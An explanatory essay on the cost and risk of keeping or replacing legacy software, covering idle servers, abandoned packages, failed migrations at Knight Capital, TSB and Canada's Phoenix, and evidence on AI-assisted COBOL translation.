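The engineers write that once a system exists, an organisation can support it, remove it carefully, or let it run until some outside event breaks it. A service without an owner is left running by default.

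### What the makers knew

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, argued that good documentation can't solve the problem, because the most important knowledge about a program exists only in the minds of the people who work on it. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, having a theory meant being able to do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

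A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, why it is written that way, and how best to change it when the world changes. Naur thought nobody could write all of this down. Changing a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and he believed that rules could not capture this judgement any more than they could capture how people recognise a face or a tune.

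One of his two examples was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. One group had written a good one, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. The second group received the full code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases it still proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted the mistakes instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without any such advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible in the code, but the later additions had made it ineffective.

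Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, and people notice the loss only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Many orphaned services are probably dead in this sense, and AI-written code that nobody has studied may be dead from the start.

Naur also claimed that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". His evidence was a couple of cases from his own experience or that of people he knew, too few to show how often documentation is enough. Organisations can recover much of what an old program does, as HHS did with its payroll rules and the IRS with its tax engine. But both agencies knew what their programs were for, and the IRS could check which differences mattered to downstream systems.

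Naur's advice for a dead program was to discard the code and let a new team solve the problem afresh. With an orphaned service, there may be nobody left who remembers what the problem was, in which case a new team can't do this.

### When is it worth switching off a server?

Suppose an unowned server costs 2,000 a year to keep. If something important depends on it, switching it off will cause an outage that costs 1 million. Let p be the probability of that outage. One year's saving justifies the risk only if:

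p × 1,000,000 < 2,000

So p must be below 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500. An engineer who has never seen the server before can't be that sure, so they leave it on. A year later another engineer does the same calculation and gets the same answer.

But running a server for ten years costs 20,000, which raises the break-even chance to about 2 percent, or 1.5 percent if later savings are discounted at 5 percent a year.

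Turning off a server can show whether anyone still uses it. When Microsoft began moving its own computing to the cloud, its engineers found that its servers used only about 6 percent of their processing capacity on average, according to *Microsoft uses a scream test to silence its unused servers* (2022). Some used 2 percent or less around the clock. The engineers first looked for a recorded owner, and some owners agreed to retire their servers. But Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* explains that the company didn't always know who owned a machine. The engineers therefore turned off relatively inactive servers and waited to see if anyone "screamed".

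Suppose a test like this takes 500 of staff time and reveals nine out of ten important dependencies. When it reveals one, engineers turn the server back on quickly, and the interruption costs 5,000 instead of 1 million. If S is the total saving from a server that turns out not to be needed, the expected gain is:

S × (1 − p) − 500 − p × (0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000)

Switching the server off is worthwhile as long as the chance that something important needs it is below these levels:

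| Savings counted | Without a test | With a test |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Ten years | 2% | 16% |

If an engineer is 90 percent sure that nothing important needs a server, and counts ten years of savings from retiring it, then switching it off as a test, and leaving it off if nobody complains, is probably worthwhile. The engineer shouldn't shut it down permanently without that test.

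The assumption that the test finds nine in ten dependencies is too optimistic for some kinds of work. If a program uses the server on one day a year, perhaps to prepare annual tax forms, a week-long test at a random time has about a 1 in 50 chance of detecting the dependency.

Even when the expected savings from switching off idle servers exceed the expected losses, the engineer may hesitate. Suppose a company has 1,000 idle servers, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being needed. Switching them all off without a test would save 2 million in the first year and cause one outage on average, costing 1 million, so the company should do it. But there is a 63 percent chance of at least one outage, for which the engineer, like the manager of a failed migration, would get the blame.

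### How many servers are doing nothing?

*Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) provides the best-known measurements of idle servers. It classes a server as comatose if it has shown no user, network, memory or processor activity for at least six months. In 2014, about 30 percent of 4,000 servers at five sites were comatose. The next year, the share was 23 percent in a new group of seven sites.

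Many companies now run several virtual machines (simulated computers) on one physical server, partly to avoid wasting hardware. About 30 percent of the virtual machines in the 2015 data were also comatose, so sharing hardware had evidently not stopped people from forgetting what they had set up.

*The Case of the Zombie Servers*, an article from the environmental group NRDC, applied the 2014 result to the whole United States and estimated that as many as 3.6 million of 12 million business servers were effectively abandoned. Five sites are too few to support a national figure. The data also came from TSO Logic, which sells software for finding this kind of waste, and its customers may not be typical. It is also unclear how long the servers were observed, because Koomey and Taylor say they divided the six months into 5,760 quarter-hour intervals, which cover only 60 days.

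TSO Logic measured four of the 2014 sites again after their managers had seen the data, and the share of comatose servers had fallen from 34 percent to 8 percent in a year. Some of these sites had added servers, which also lowers the share, but the sites would have needed more than four times as many servers to explain the whole drop. Most of the comatose servers had apparently stayed on because nobody had the information or took responsibility for acting on it. Koomey and Taylor don't say whether any of the shutdowns caused an outage, so their study can't be used to estimate p.

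### Abandoned packages

Idle servers are mostly examples of neglect without dependence, but open-source packages often have many dependents when their maintainers leave. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues studied 28,100 npm packages, about 78 percent of those with at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They left out the rest, mostly because those packages had too little activity to tell whether their maintainers had stopped. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had announced that they were stopping, or if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years of none.

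By this strict definition, maintainers abandoned 4,108 of the packages, or 15 percent, within the six years. The abandoned packages had been about as popular as the others, so choosing a popular package gives little protection against abandonment.

The researchers then looked for public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used an abandoned package directly and were still active themselves. They found 2,288 in a random sample. Only 419 of these, or 18 percent, had removed the package by September 2023, and those took 13.5 months on average. Projects responded about as often to ordinary updates, at 17 percent, but much more often to security fixes, at 44 percent. (These two figures leave out projects that install updates automatically.)

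The removal rate is low partly because some projects became inactive before their maintainers removed the abandoned package. About half the affected projects had no "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and many were hobby projects or personal websites. Keeping an abandoned package can also be reasonable, because the code usually keeps working for some time and may never cause trouble while the project lasts. *Designing Abandabot*, an interview study with 22 maintainers, found that how much an abandoned package mattered depended on how deeply a project relied on it, whether there were alternatives, how important its function was, and outside pressures.

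Information again seems to make a difference. At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package if its maintainers had posted a notice that they were stopping. Miller and colleagues allowed for differences between the projects, but maintainers who post a notice may also be more likely to recommend a replacement, which would itself make switching easier. Without a notice, users often can't tell whether a package is abandoned or simply finished.

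Maintainers who want to warn their users have no good tool for finding the active projects that depend directly on their package. Abandoned packages had an average of only about 19 such dependents on GitHub, few enough to contact one by one, but GitHub's list often shows thousands of projects, many of them inactive or only indirectly dependent. Many new projects also start using packages that are already abandoned.

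Miller (2026), in *Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software*, tested a tool meant to give users better information about abandoned packages. It uses a language model to predict which ones would matter to a particular project. In a survey of 124 developers, the predictions scored 0.68 out of 1 for agreement with the developers' first judgements, and 0.84 after the developers had read the tool's reasoning. The second score is probably too high, since people tend to agree with an answer they are shown.

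### Abandoned storage that programs still use

Some owners do switch a service off without finding out who still uses it. *8 Million Requests Later*, by the security company watchTowr, describes a search for abandoned "buckets", which are named storage spaces that customers rent from Amazon. When a customer deleted a bucket, somebody else could register the same name, and any program that still had the old address would request files from the new owner.

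Starting in November 2024, the researchers registered about 150 of these names for a little over $400 in total. Within two months the buckets had received more than 8 million requests, including some from government and military networks, banks and universities. The requests were for software updates, ready-to-run programs and settings for secure connections, among other things. An attacker could have sent back malicious files. One bucket had belonged to a supplier. The US government's cybersecurity agency had linked to the supplier's software patch in a 2012 security notice, and the link was still on the agency's website.

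The 8 million requests could have come from far fewer dependents. They average roughly 900 per bucket per day, and a single program that checks for updates every two minutes would make 720 a day. The researchers picked names that looked interesting, so their buckets were probably busier than most abandoned ones. Amazon has since taken control of all the researchers' buckets to prevent misuse.

Still, the case shows a weakness in waiting for complaints. Before watchTowr registered the names, these programs had been requesting files that no longer existed, in some cases perhaps for years. Either nobody noticed or the complaints never reached anyone who acted on them. A program that fails to fetch an update usually keeps running the old version, so its users may miss security fixes without noticing anything to complain about.

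### Knight Capital

Unused code that stays in place can also cause serious harm. In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August that year, code it had stopped using nine years earlier started running again and lost the firm over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened.

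The code, called Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped it once the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the same setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop.

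The system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had the old code, so they started to run Power Peg too.

Knight could have prevented the loss in several ways. The SEC said that a second person checking the installation could have noticed the missed server, and that a test in 2005 could have revealed the problem with the counter. Before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The firm had no automatic limit that would have halted the orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

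The accident happened while Knight was trying to remove the old code, so it also shows the danger of removing code incompletely. But removing it in 2003 would probably have been much safer than removing it nine years later as part of a rushed change to a live trading system, because in 2003 the people who had used Power Peg were presumably still around and no new code relied on its setting.

Storing the code cost Knight almost nothing, so running costs alone would never have justified the effort of deleting it. Running costs also understate the cost of keeping the unowned server. If keeping it carries a 0.5 percent chance each year of an accident or break-in that costs 1 million, that adds an expected 5,000 a year to the 2,000 it costs to run. The break-even chance of an outage, counting one year and no test, then rises from 0.2 percent to 0.7 percent. The risk may also grow over time, since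 an unmaintained server is unlikely to have the latest security fixes.

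## How are old systems removed, and what goes wrong?

Knight Capital stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, which is the last step in removing a system. The earlier steps are to find what depends on the system, prevent new dependents, offer a substitute, move the users, test whether anyone is left and switch the system off. Moving the users usually costs the most, and the worst failures happen during that step.

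### From finding dependents to deleting the code

Before removing an old system, engineers at Google search the company's code for everything that calls it. They then sample its live traffic to catch dependents the search missed. Sometimes they rename an internal part that no other team should be using, to see whose programs stop working. The results can lead them to reconsider the removal.

The next step, stopping new uses, is easy to overlook. Programmers copy existing code, and most of it uses the old system, so new uses keep appearing. Suppose 500 programs depend on the old system, a team moves 20 of them a month, and other programmers write 15 new ones a month. The total falls by only five a month, so the job takes more than eight years. If the team can block new uses, the job takes just over two years.

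Google blocks new uses of deprecated systems, such as its old hash tables, except those on a list of exceptions. A separate tool warns programmers when they add a call to a deprecated system and suggests the replacement. It checks only the lines they have just changed, because people who see warnings everywhere learn to ignore them.

A replacement rarely matches the old system exactly, since users would gain nothing by moving to an identical one. Somebody therefore has to check whether the new system supports each use of the old one. Google's engineers have found that moving to an entirely new system is extremely expensive and that people often underestimate the cost, so improving the old system in place can be the better choice.

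Once nobody uses the system, the team can switch it off and delete the code. Google keeps past versions of its code searchable, so engineers can still find deleted code. This also helps reassure colleagues who are fond of it.

### Advisory and compulsory deprecation

Google distinguishes two kinds of deprecation. In an advisory deprecation, the old system's owners announce that a better one exists and hope users will move to it, but they set no deadline and provide little or no help. In a compulsory deprecation, they set a date after which the old system will stop working.

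At Google, advisory deprecation slightly reduces new uses of an old system but rarely gets existing users to move. It works best when the new system is dramatically better, and even then some users stay behind, as you would expect if the old system's owner gets the savings while each user has to do the work of moving.

A deadline also needs enforcement. The team in charge must have the power to break the systems of users who ignore repeated warnings, or users will keep putting their own work first. The team also needs enough staff to do much of the migration itself. Otherwise users see the deadline as an order to do extra work with no extra money.

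One specialised team can also do the work with less total effort. Suppose a team's first move takes ten days, but each later one takes two because it has built tools and seen most of the problems. If 100 teams each move themselves, they spend 1,000 days of work in total. The specialised team could move all 100 with 208 days of work.

Compulsory deprecation can still fail at the end. If the last remaining user is a system that the whole organisation needs, managers may be unwilling to break it to meet a deadline, so that one dependency can block the removal. Organisations can also handle only a limited number of removals at once, since each one takes time from both users and the team in charge.

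### Planned outages

In the months and weeks before a final switch-off, Google's engineers often turn the old system off for announced periods of increasing length. Short outages find frequent users at little cost, and longer ones find some of the rest. If a dependent uses the system briefly at regular intervals, the chance that a randomly timed outage will affect it is roughly the length of the outage divided by the interval:

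| Dependent uses the system | One-hour outage | One-day outage | One-week outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| Once a day | 4% | Certain | Certain |
| Once a month | 0.1% | 3% | 23% |
| Once a year | 0.01% | 0.3% | 2% |

The team therefore has to look in the code or the system's records for programs that use the system only once a year, or schedule an outage for when those programs are due to run. An outage also reveals a dependent program only if somebody notices the failure, and the programs that kept requesting files from abandoned Amazon storage buckets show that failures can go unnoticed.

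Google also takes down Chubby, a lock service that it has no plans to remove. A lock service lets programs on many computers agree on which of them may do something, such as change a shared file. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams began to assume it never would, and built services that could not work without it. When it did fail, some of those services failed too, often in ways the public could see.

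Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from its book on running reliable services, explains that users build on the performance they actually get, whatever the owner promised. This is close to Hyrum's law. Google's engineers therefore keep Chubby from being much more reliable than its target. If it hasn't failed enough on its own in a quarter, they take it down on purpose.

For example, a target of 99.99 percent allows about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter. If a service has been down for only three minutes that quarter, its engineers can take it down for another ten without missing the target. A team whose code wrongly assumes the service is always available then discovers the mistake soon after writing the code, while it is still easy to fix.

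Chubby may have just as many dependents after these outages, but more of them can function without it for a while. The method suits an internal service whose users can prepare for failures, but it would be much harder to justify for a payroll system on payday.

### All at once, piece by piece, or side by side

An organisation can move everyone to a new system at once, replace the old one piece by piece, or run both side by side until it trusts the new one. Many projects combine these methods.

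Moving everyone at once is usually the quickest and cheapest method if it works. Engineers copy the data over a weekend, and on Monday everyone starts using the new system. But a serious fault then affects everyone on the same day. If the new system lacks some function, the organisation may also have to keep the old one running to provide it.

The piece-by-piece method is called the strangler fig pattern, after a tree that grows around another tree and gradually replaces it. Engineers put a router between the old system and its dependents. At first the router passes every request to the old system. The engineers then build one function in the new system, such as producing payslips, and have the router send payslip requests there. The dependents still use the same interface, so they don't need to change. If the new function fails, the engineers can switch those requests back to the old system.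 They move the other functions in the same way until the old system receives no requests.

Böhm and colleagues include this kind of routing in their method for modernising the port company's software. They also warn that years of growth have tied the software's parts closely together, so replacing them one at a time is hard. Karper and colleagues cite an older design with a similar purpose. It connects the old system's business rules to a new layer so that the organisation can keep working during the replacement.

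The strangler fig pattern takes longer than moving everyone at once, and engineers may have to keep two copies of the same data consistent throughout. The main danger is stopping halfway. Suppose a replacement has ten pieces, and during each one there is a 5 percent chance that managers cut the funding. The chance of finishing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases, the organisation is left with parts of both systems. It still has some new functions in use, whereas an all-at-once project delivers almost nothing if managers cancel it before the move.

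When the old and new systems run side by side, both process the same inputs and staff compare the results. Only the old system's results count until the new one has proved reliable. This suits payroll and tax, where the results are numbers that staff can compare directly. It is less useful for testing a banking website, since customers will not do all their banking twice.

Running both systems is expensive, and staff have to investigate every difference between them. They need a rule for when to stop, but a strict rule can be very hard to meet. The IRS, for example, set a target of 38 cycles in a row without a defect. If each cycle had a 2 percent chance of revealing a defect, the chance of meeting that target would be 46 percent. With a 5 percent chance per cycle, it would be 14 percent. An organisation that insists on perfect agreement may therefore keep both systems for years.

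An old system and its replacement also get harder to separate over time. Google's engineers have found that programmers write code to translate between the two, and that each system may come to depend on the other. The new system develops more slowly because it has to stay compatible with the old one.

### TSB's migration weekend

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB the next year. It planned to move TSB to a new version of its own banking system, which its technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. TSB said the move would save £160 million a year, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown*.

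TSB moved most of its operations and customer data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but many customers could not use their accounts. Online and mobile banking failed, so customers overloaded the bank's phone lines. Others queued in branches, where the computers were also slow or faulty. Some customers could see other people's accounts.

The failure left up to 1.9 million people unable to bank online, some for weeks, and cost TSB £330 million, according to *TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown*. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) reports 225,492 complaints and £32.7 million in compensation over the following year. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December 2018. Its two regulators later fined it £48.65 million in total.

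Much of the trouble began with the timetable. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) criticises TSB for choosing a date, November 2017, and planning backwards from it. When TSB realised it would miss that date, it publicly promised to move in early 2018, almost a month before it had finished the new plan. The project soon fell behind again. Tests that should have followed one another ran at the same time, and the last of them ended the day before the board met to approve the move.

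One more test would probably have prevented much of the damage. The new system used two data centres at once, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use, but a few weeks before the move it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. Its technology staff saw this as a purely technical matter and did not refer it to the board. After the move, errors in how the two centres were set up cut customers off from online and mobile banking. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks the full test would probably have revealed the problem.

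TSB had already moved some smaller services to the new system. This should have helped, but it also restricted testing. According to Tech Monitor, TSB had no separate environment for performance tests, so testers had to avoid disrupting the services already in use. Some of those services had been slow to recover from faults. TSB treated this as a normal, temporary problem and expected the system to mature before the main move.

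TSB had the right to stay on Lloyds's system until 2024, so it had time to delay the move, but it could not go back once the data had moved. The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB hired to investigate, accepted that moving everyone at once is the fastest and cheapest method. Computer Weekly reports that the firm criticised the fact that nobody had shown the board a full range of alternatives.

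### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government approved C$155 million to build and introduce Phoenix, its new pay system. In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that it would cost C$274 million. The department in charge worked with IBM to cut the project to fit the budget rather than ask for more money.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that Phoenix's project executives had removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including processing retroactive pay. The executives also shortened the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two. Auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions planned for Phoenix's launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed testing and nobody had retested them.

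The executives had planned to try Phoenix with one department while the old system continued to issue the real pay. They cancelled the trial in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and they had no time to reschedule without delaying the launch. The defects were an even stronger reason to postpone the launch than to postpone the trial.

In February 2016 the consulting firm Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider this advice before the first 34 departments and agencies moved to Phoenix on 24 February. The other 67 followed in April.

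The government was also replacing about 1,200 pay advisers in departments with 460 at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, many of whom were new to the work. Officials expected each adviser to handle 200 employees' files, then 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015 they knew the real figure was about 150, so the centre could handle 69,000 files. It already had 92,000, and the government went on to give it another 92,000. Phoenix would have had to make each adviser more than two and a half times as productive for the centre to keep up.

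About half of employees had a pay error in one pay period in April 2017, up from 30 percent a year earlier. By June 2017, there were more than 494,500 outstanding pay requests. The government had expected to save C$70 million a year, but it spent at least C$3.5 billion on Phoenix between 2017 and June 2025, according to CP24's *Federal government moving ahead with new pay system to replace Phoenix* (2025). That equals 50 years of the expected savings, although some of the money would have been spent on running any pay system.

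The auditors documented what the executives did wrong but could not fully explain it. *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) asks why nobody stopped the project and says the audit cannot answer that. One likely reason is that the executives reported to a deputy minister who had no independent source of advice about the project. The executives could cut functions to stay within budget without anyone above them seeing how this affected the system.

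Canada now has to replace Phoenix while correcting its mistakes. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2026) reports that the government's pay centre had a backlog of more than 233,000 transactions in September 2025, and warns that errors could carry over to the new system, Dayforce. In January 2026 the government shortened the schedule for moving departments to Dayforce by about three years, which leaves less time to clear the backlog. Medicine Hat News (2026) reports that the replacement is estimated to cost over C$4.2 billion, but that the auditors think the government has managed the change well so far.

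### A replacement that worked

The new IRS tax engine, which has been running since 2025, also had serious problems along the way, but the IRS dealt with them differently.

| | TSB | Phoenix | IRS tax engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moved | Most of a bank, in one weekend | 101 departments and agencies, in two months | Two programs within a larger system |
| Problem before launch | Testers checked one data centre instead of two | Functions failed tests and nobody retested them | Engine was too slow, so engineers gave it more computing capacity |
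| Response to delay | Overlapped and reduced tests | Cut functions and cancelled the trial | Postponed the launch |
| Way back | None | Hardly any planning for one | Old programs could keep running |

The IRS was under pressure too, and began its parallel run without meeting its own target for defects. This was a much smaller risk than TSB took, because in a parallel run the old programs still update the real accounts. The agency accepted a delay to the launch itself.

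Testing was also easier for the IRS, because it could compare the new engine's results with the old system's. TSB could not have tested its website and app this way.

A bank can still move its customers in stages. IBM, which helped TSB recover, described how it had moved another financial organisation to a new core banking system. The team carried out several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed the problems they revealed. It then opened the system to people working on the project, followed by other staff, selected groups of customers, new customers and finally existing customers. IBM has an interest in making its work look good, and its account, as quoted in Computer Weekly, includes no figures. But the method would have given TSB several chances to discover that its system was not ready, as long as the later groups were large enough to strain it.

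Caution made the IRS project slow. Replacing two programs took about nine years, whereas HHS replaced its payroll system in eight months.

### How often do replacements fail?

Public examples are a poor guide to how often replacements fail. TSB and Phoenix are well documented because they went so badly that regulators and auditors investigated them. Suppose 30 of 100 replacements fail, and half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes become public. People who heard about those 15 failures and seven successes might conclude that 68 percent of replacements fail. Case studies from vendors, by contrast, overrepresent successes.

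The answer also depends on what counts as failure. Phoenix's executives made the project fit its budget by removing functions, so in April 2016 it might have counted as a success in a survey of only cost and completion. TSB's migration was a disaster for its customers, but the bank did leave Lloyds's system. If it then saved the £160 million a year it had expected, it would have recovered the £330 million in about two years. The IRS engine is now in use, but it would count as a failure if judged by its original schedule.

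A fairer estimate would start from a list of projects made before anyone knew how they would end. The GAO's 2019 list of ten federal systems comes close, and agencies had replaced three of them by early 2025. But the GAO picked those systems because they were in especially poor condition, and an unfinished project has not necessarily failed.

The GAO's review of modernisation grants uses a more precise measure, whether projects saved as much as planned. Of the six completed projects the GAO could judge, four had saved less. With so few projects, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share that fall short runs from about 22 to 96 percent. In the earlier example, the 60 million replacement was worth starting only if its chance of failure was below 27 percent. That threshold lies within the interval, so these six results could not settle whether to go ahead, even if missing a savings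 target counted as failure.

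## Has AI made old software cheap to replace?

Engineers can now give an AI model a COBOL program and usually get back a Java or Python version that behaves the same way. Replacing a whole system also involves working out which business rules the old code contains, testing the new version, moving the data and switching over everything that depends on the old system. AI is becoming good at the work on code, but there is much less evidence that it helps with the last two tasks.

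### Reading the old code

Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) argues that modernisation stalled for years because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in this argument, but this was the problem at the energy company whose staff disagreed about what their old system did.

AI seems to speed up this work. Kalohia (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements*, used it to recover business requirements from 3.4 million lines of old mainframe code, and the analysis went a little over three times as fast.

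COBOL is harder for AI than most languages. *SEDCoT* (2026), which describes a translation method, points out that models have little public COBOL to learn from. The language also has its own decimal arithmetic, and its variables may start with values the programmer never wrote down.

COBOL is also hard to translate because it defines data separately from the calculations that use it. Suppose a payroll program multiplies a 3,000 bonus by the fraction of the year an employee worked, say eight months out of twelve. If the definition allows that fraction two decimal places, COBOL stores 0.66, because it drops extra digits unless the programmer asks for rounding. The employee gets 1,980, but a translator who saw only the calculation would write a program that pays 2,000.

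In *CoSTAR*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to look up these definitions and mention the important ones when summarising code. On a company's confidential COBOL, their model scored 4 to 8 percent higher for accuracy, completeness and conciseness than the company's existing model, which was about thirty times as large. A bank that wants to keep its code in-house could run the smaller model on its own computers.

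A summary of the code still leaves out why a rule exists. The code might show that one group of employees gets paid a day early, but not whether a union contract still requires it. HKU SPACE's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, a repost of a vendor's article, says that AI needs context the source code can't provide, and that mainframe projects succeed or fail at the stage of understanding the old system.

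### OpenAI's tests

In October 2026, OpenAI announced two tests of its models on old languages in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*. In one, a model has to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages and make it compatible with SQLite, a widely used database program. Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*, reports an average success rate of 87.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 26.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate rose from 10.9 to 72.1 percent in COBOL and from 21.4 to 83.5 percent in Fortran, an old scientific language.

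The other test is closer to what a bank or tax agency needs. The model has to move an existing COBOL program to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust without changing what it does. Hidden tests compare the outputs byte for byte, and a migration counts as a success only if every test passes. The model has to reproduce details such as how the program rounds extra decimals and handles missing records, according to 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 86.6 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 97.9 percent at high.

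This is a strong result, and the strict rule for passing makes it more convincing, since a dependent may rely on any detail of a program's output. But even a failure rate of 2.1 percent would leave a large institution with many faulty programs. The Bank of New York Mellon had 112,500 COBOL programs in 2012. If AI translated them all at that rate, about 2,400 would be wrong. To find them, the bank would have to create tests for its own programs, like the hidden tests OpenAI used to identify failed translations.

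Scores also vary a lot from test to test. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), an independent test of rewriting working programs in another language, the best model scored just under 70 percent in late October, and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7 percent. In April, agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 33 to 39 percent of the tasks in a benchmark of work on old languages, published by Factory (2026), which sells a coding agent. The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show a trend, so a manager would learn more from trying a model on a sample of the organisation's own programs.

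### Checking that nothing has changed

AI can also write the tests. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, ran COBOL programs and their Java translations side by side on ordinary computers. AI agents searched for inputs that would test every branch, meaning each path the code can take at a decision. The tests covered 91.9 percent of the branches in an internal program that resembled production software, and nearly all of them in two open-source programs. The Java matched the COBOL in every accepted test.

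The largest of the three programs had 4,114 lines, compared with 8.6 million in Wisconsin's benefits system. The method also replaces everything connected to the program with simple stand-ins, so it can't reveal anything that nobody knew depended on the program.

Even a large set of tests can miss a rare case. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a system that tries to prove that a Python translation matches the original COBOL. A rule-based program writes the translation, and a solver (a program that checks logical formulas) either proves the two equivalent or finds an input for which they differ. In the second case, a language model can try to repair the translation. A proof covers every input, but only for the system's representation of the COBOL, so a mistake in that representation could go unnoticed.

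### Real projects

There is less evidence from live systems, and most of it comes from vendors. Cognition's *How Devin Is Modernizing COBOL at Fortune 500 Companies* (2026) reports that several large companies used its coding agent, Devin, over eight months. The agent documented millions of lines of code, moved a customs workflow from COBOL to Amazon's cloud, and changed how hundreds of programs handle tax identification numbers. One workflow is much less than a whole system, but engineers replacing a system gradually move pieces like it.

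In the most striking claim about speed, a team reportedly used AI to copy the behaviour of a COBOL compiler in 70,000 lines of Rust in three days. The claim is an anonymous story from an industry retreat, which Mobaxterm's *AI Code Porting Breakthrough* (2026) retells without giving a cost. Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence that AI makes a payroll system easy to replace, because that also requires moving employee records and continuing to send files to the pension fund.

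In a much larger attempt, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, planned to use AI to move more than 60 million lines of the Social Security Administration's code out of COBOL within months. Lin and colleagues, citing earlier reports, say the effort failed after nearly a year. They don't establish why, and models have improved a great deal since it began, so the failure is weak evidence about what today's models could do. But even if the AI had translated the code perfectly, a few months would have been very little time to find and move everything that depends on a national benefits system.

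### If building cost a third as much

In the earlier example, a replacement cost 60 million to build and was worth starting only if its chance of failure was below 27 percent. Suppose AI cuts the building cost to 20 million and changes nothing else. A success now gains 100 million and a failure loses 120 million. With p as the chance of failure, the expected gain, in millions, is:

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 120 = 100 − 220p

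| Chance of failure | Gain if building costs 60 million | Gain if building costs 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 100 |
| 20% | 16 | 56 |
| 27% | about 0 | 41 |
| 40% | −28 | 12 |
| 45% | −39 | about 0 |
| 60% | −72 | −32 |

The organisation can now accept up to a 45 percent chance of failure. Many replacements that were sensible to postpone a few years ago would be worth starting today.

A cut to 20 million is optimistic, though. Suppose the original 60 million consisted of 10 million each for reading the code, recovering the rules, translating, testing, moving the data and switching the dependents. AI would have to do the first four tasks for nothing to bring the total down to 20 million. If it cut the cost of those four to a third, the total would be about 33 million, and the highest acceptable chance of failure would be 39 percent.

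AI can also make the old system cheaper to keep. If it cut the running cost from 10 million to 8 million a year, replacement would save only 4 million a year, worth 80 million today. Even if the replacement cost 20 million to build, the project would be worth starting only if its chance of failure was below 33 percent.

Falling prices are also a reason to wait. Even if the 20 million project were certain to succeed, waiting a year would save money if the cost of building it fell by more than 5 million in that time. Models are improving so quickly that some managers could reasonably expect such a fall, but they could make the same argument for waiting again next year.

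### Gartner's forecast

The consulting firm Gartner (2026) predicts that more than 70 percent of the mainframe exit projects begun in 2026 will fail to produce the intended benefits, because organisations overestimate what generative AI can do. In *Overestimating GenAI will see mainframe exit projects fail* (Davison, 2026), Gartner's analyst Alessandro Galimberti says that AI tools can do less with complex old code than their marketing promises, that investors press vendors to add AI whether or not it helps, and that experienced staff are leaving. These are plausible reasons to expect trouble, but Gartner's announcement includes no survey or record of past projects to support the 70 percent figure.

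The companies that publicise each view also tend to profit from it. IBM sells mainframes, and its web page *Too Big to Fail* promotes Gartner's paper on the subject. On the day Anthropic published its article on COBOL, an IBM executive published a defence of the mainframe, *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), which argued that translating code is not the same as modernising a platform. IBM has an interest in making that argument, but it is correct.

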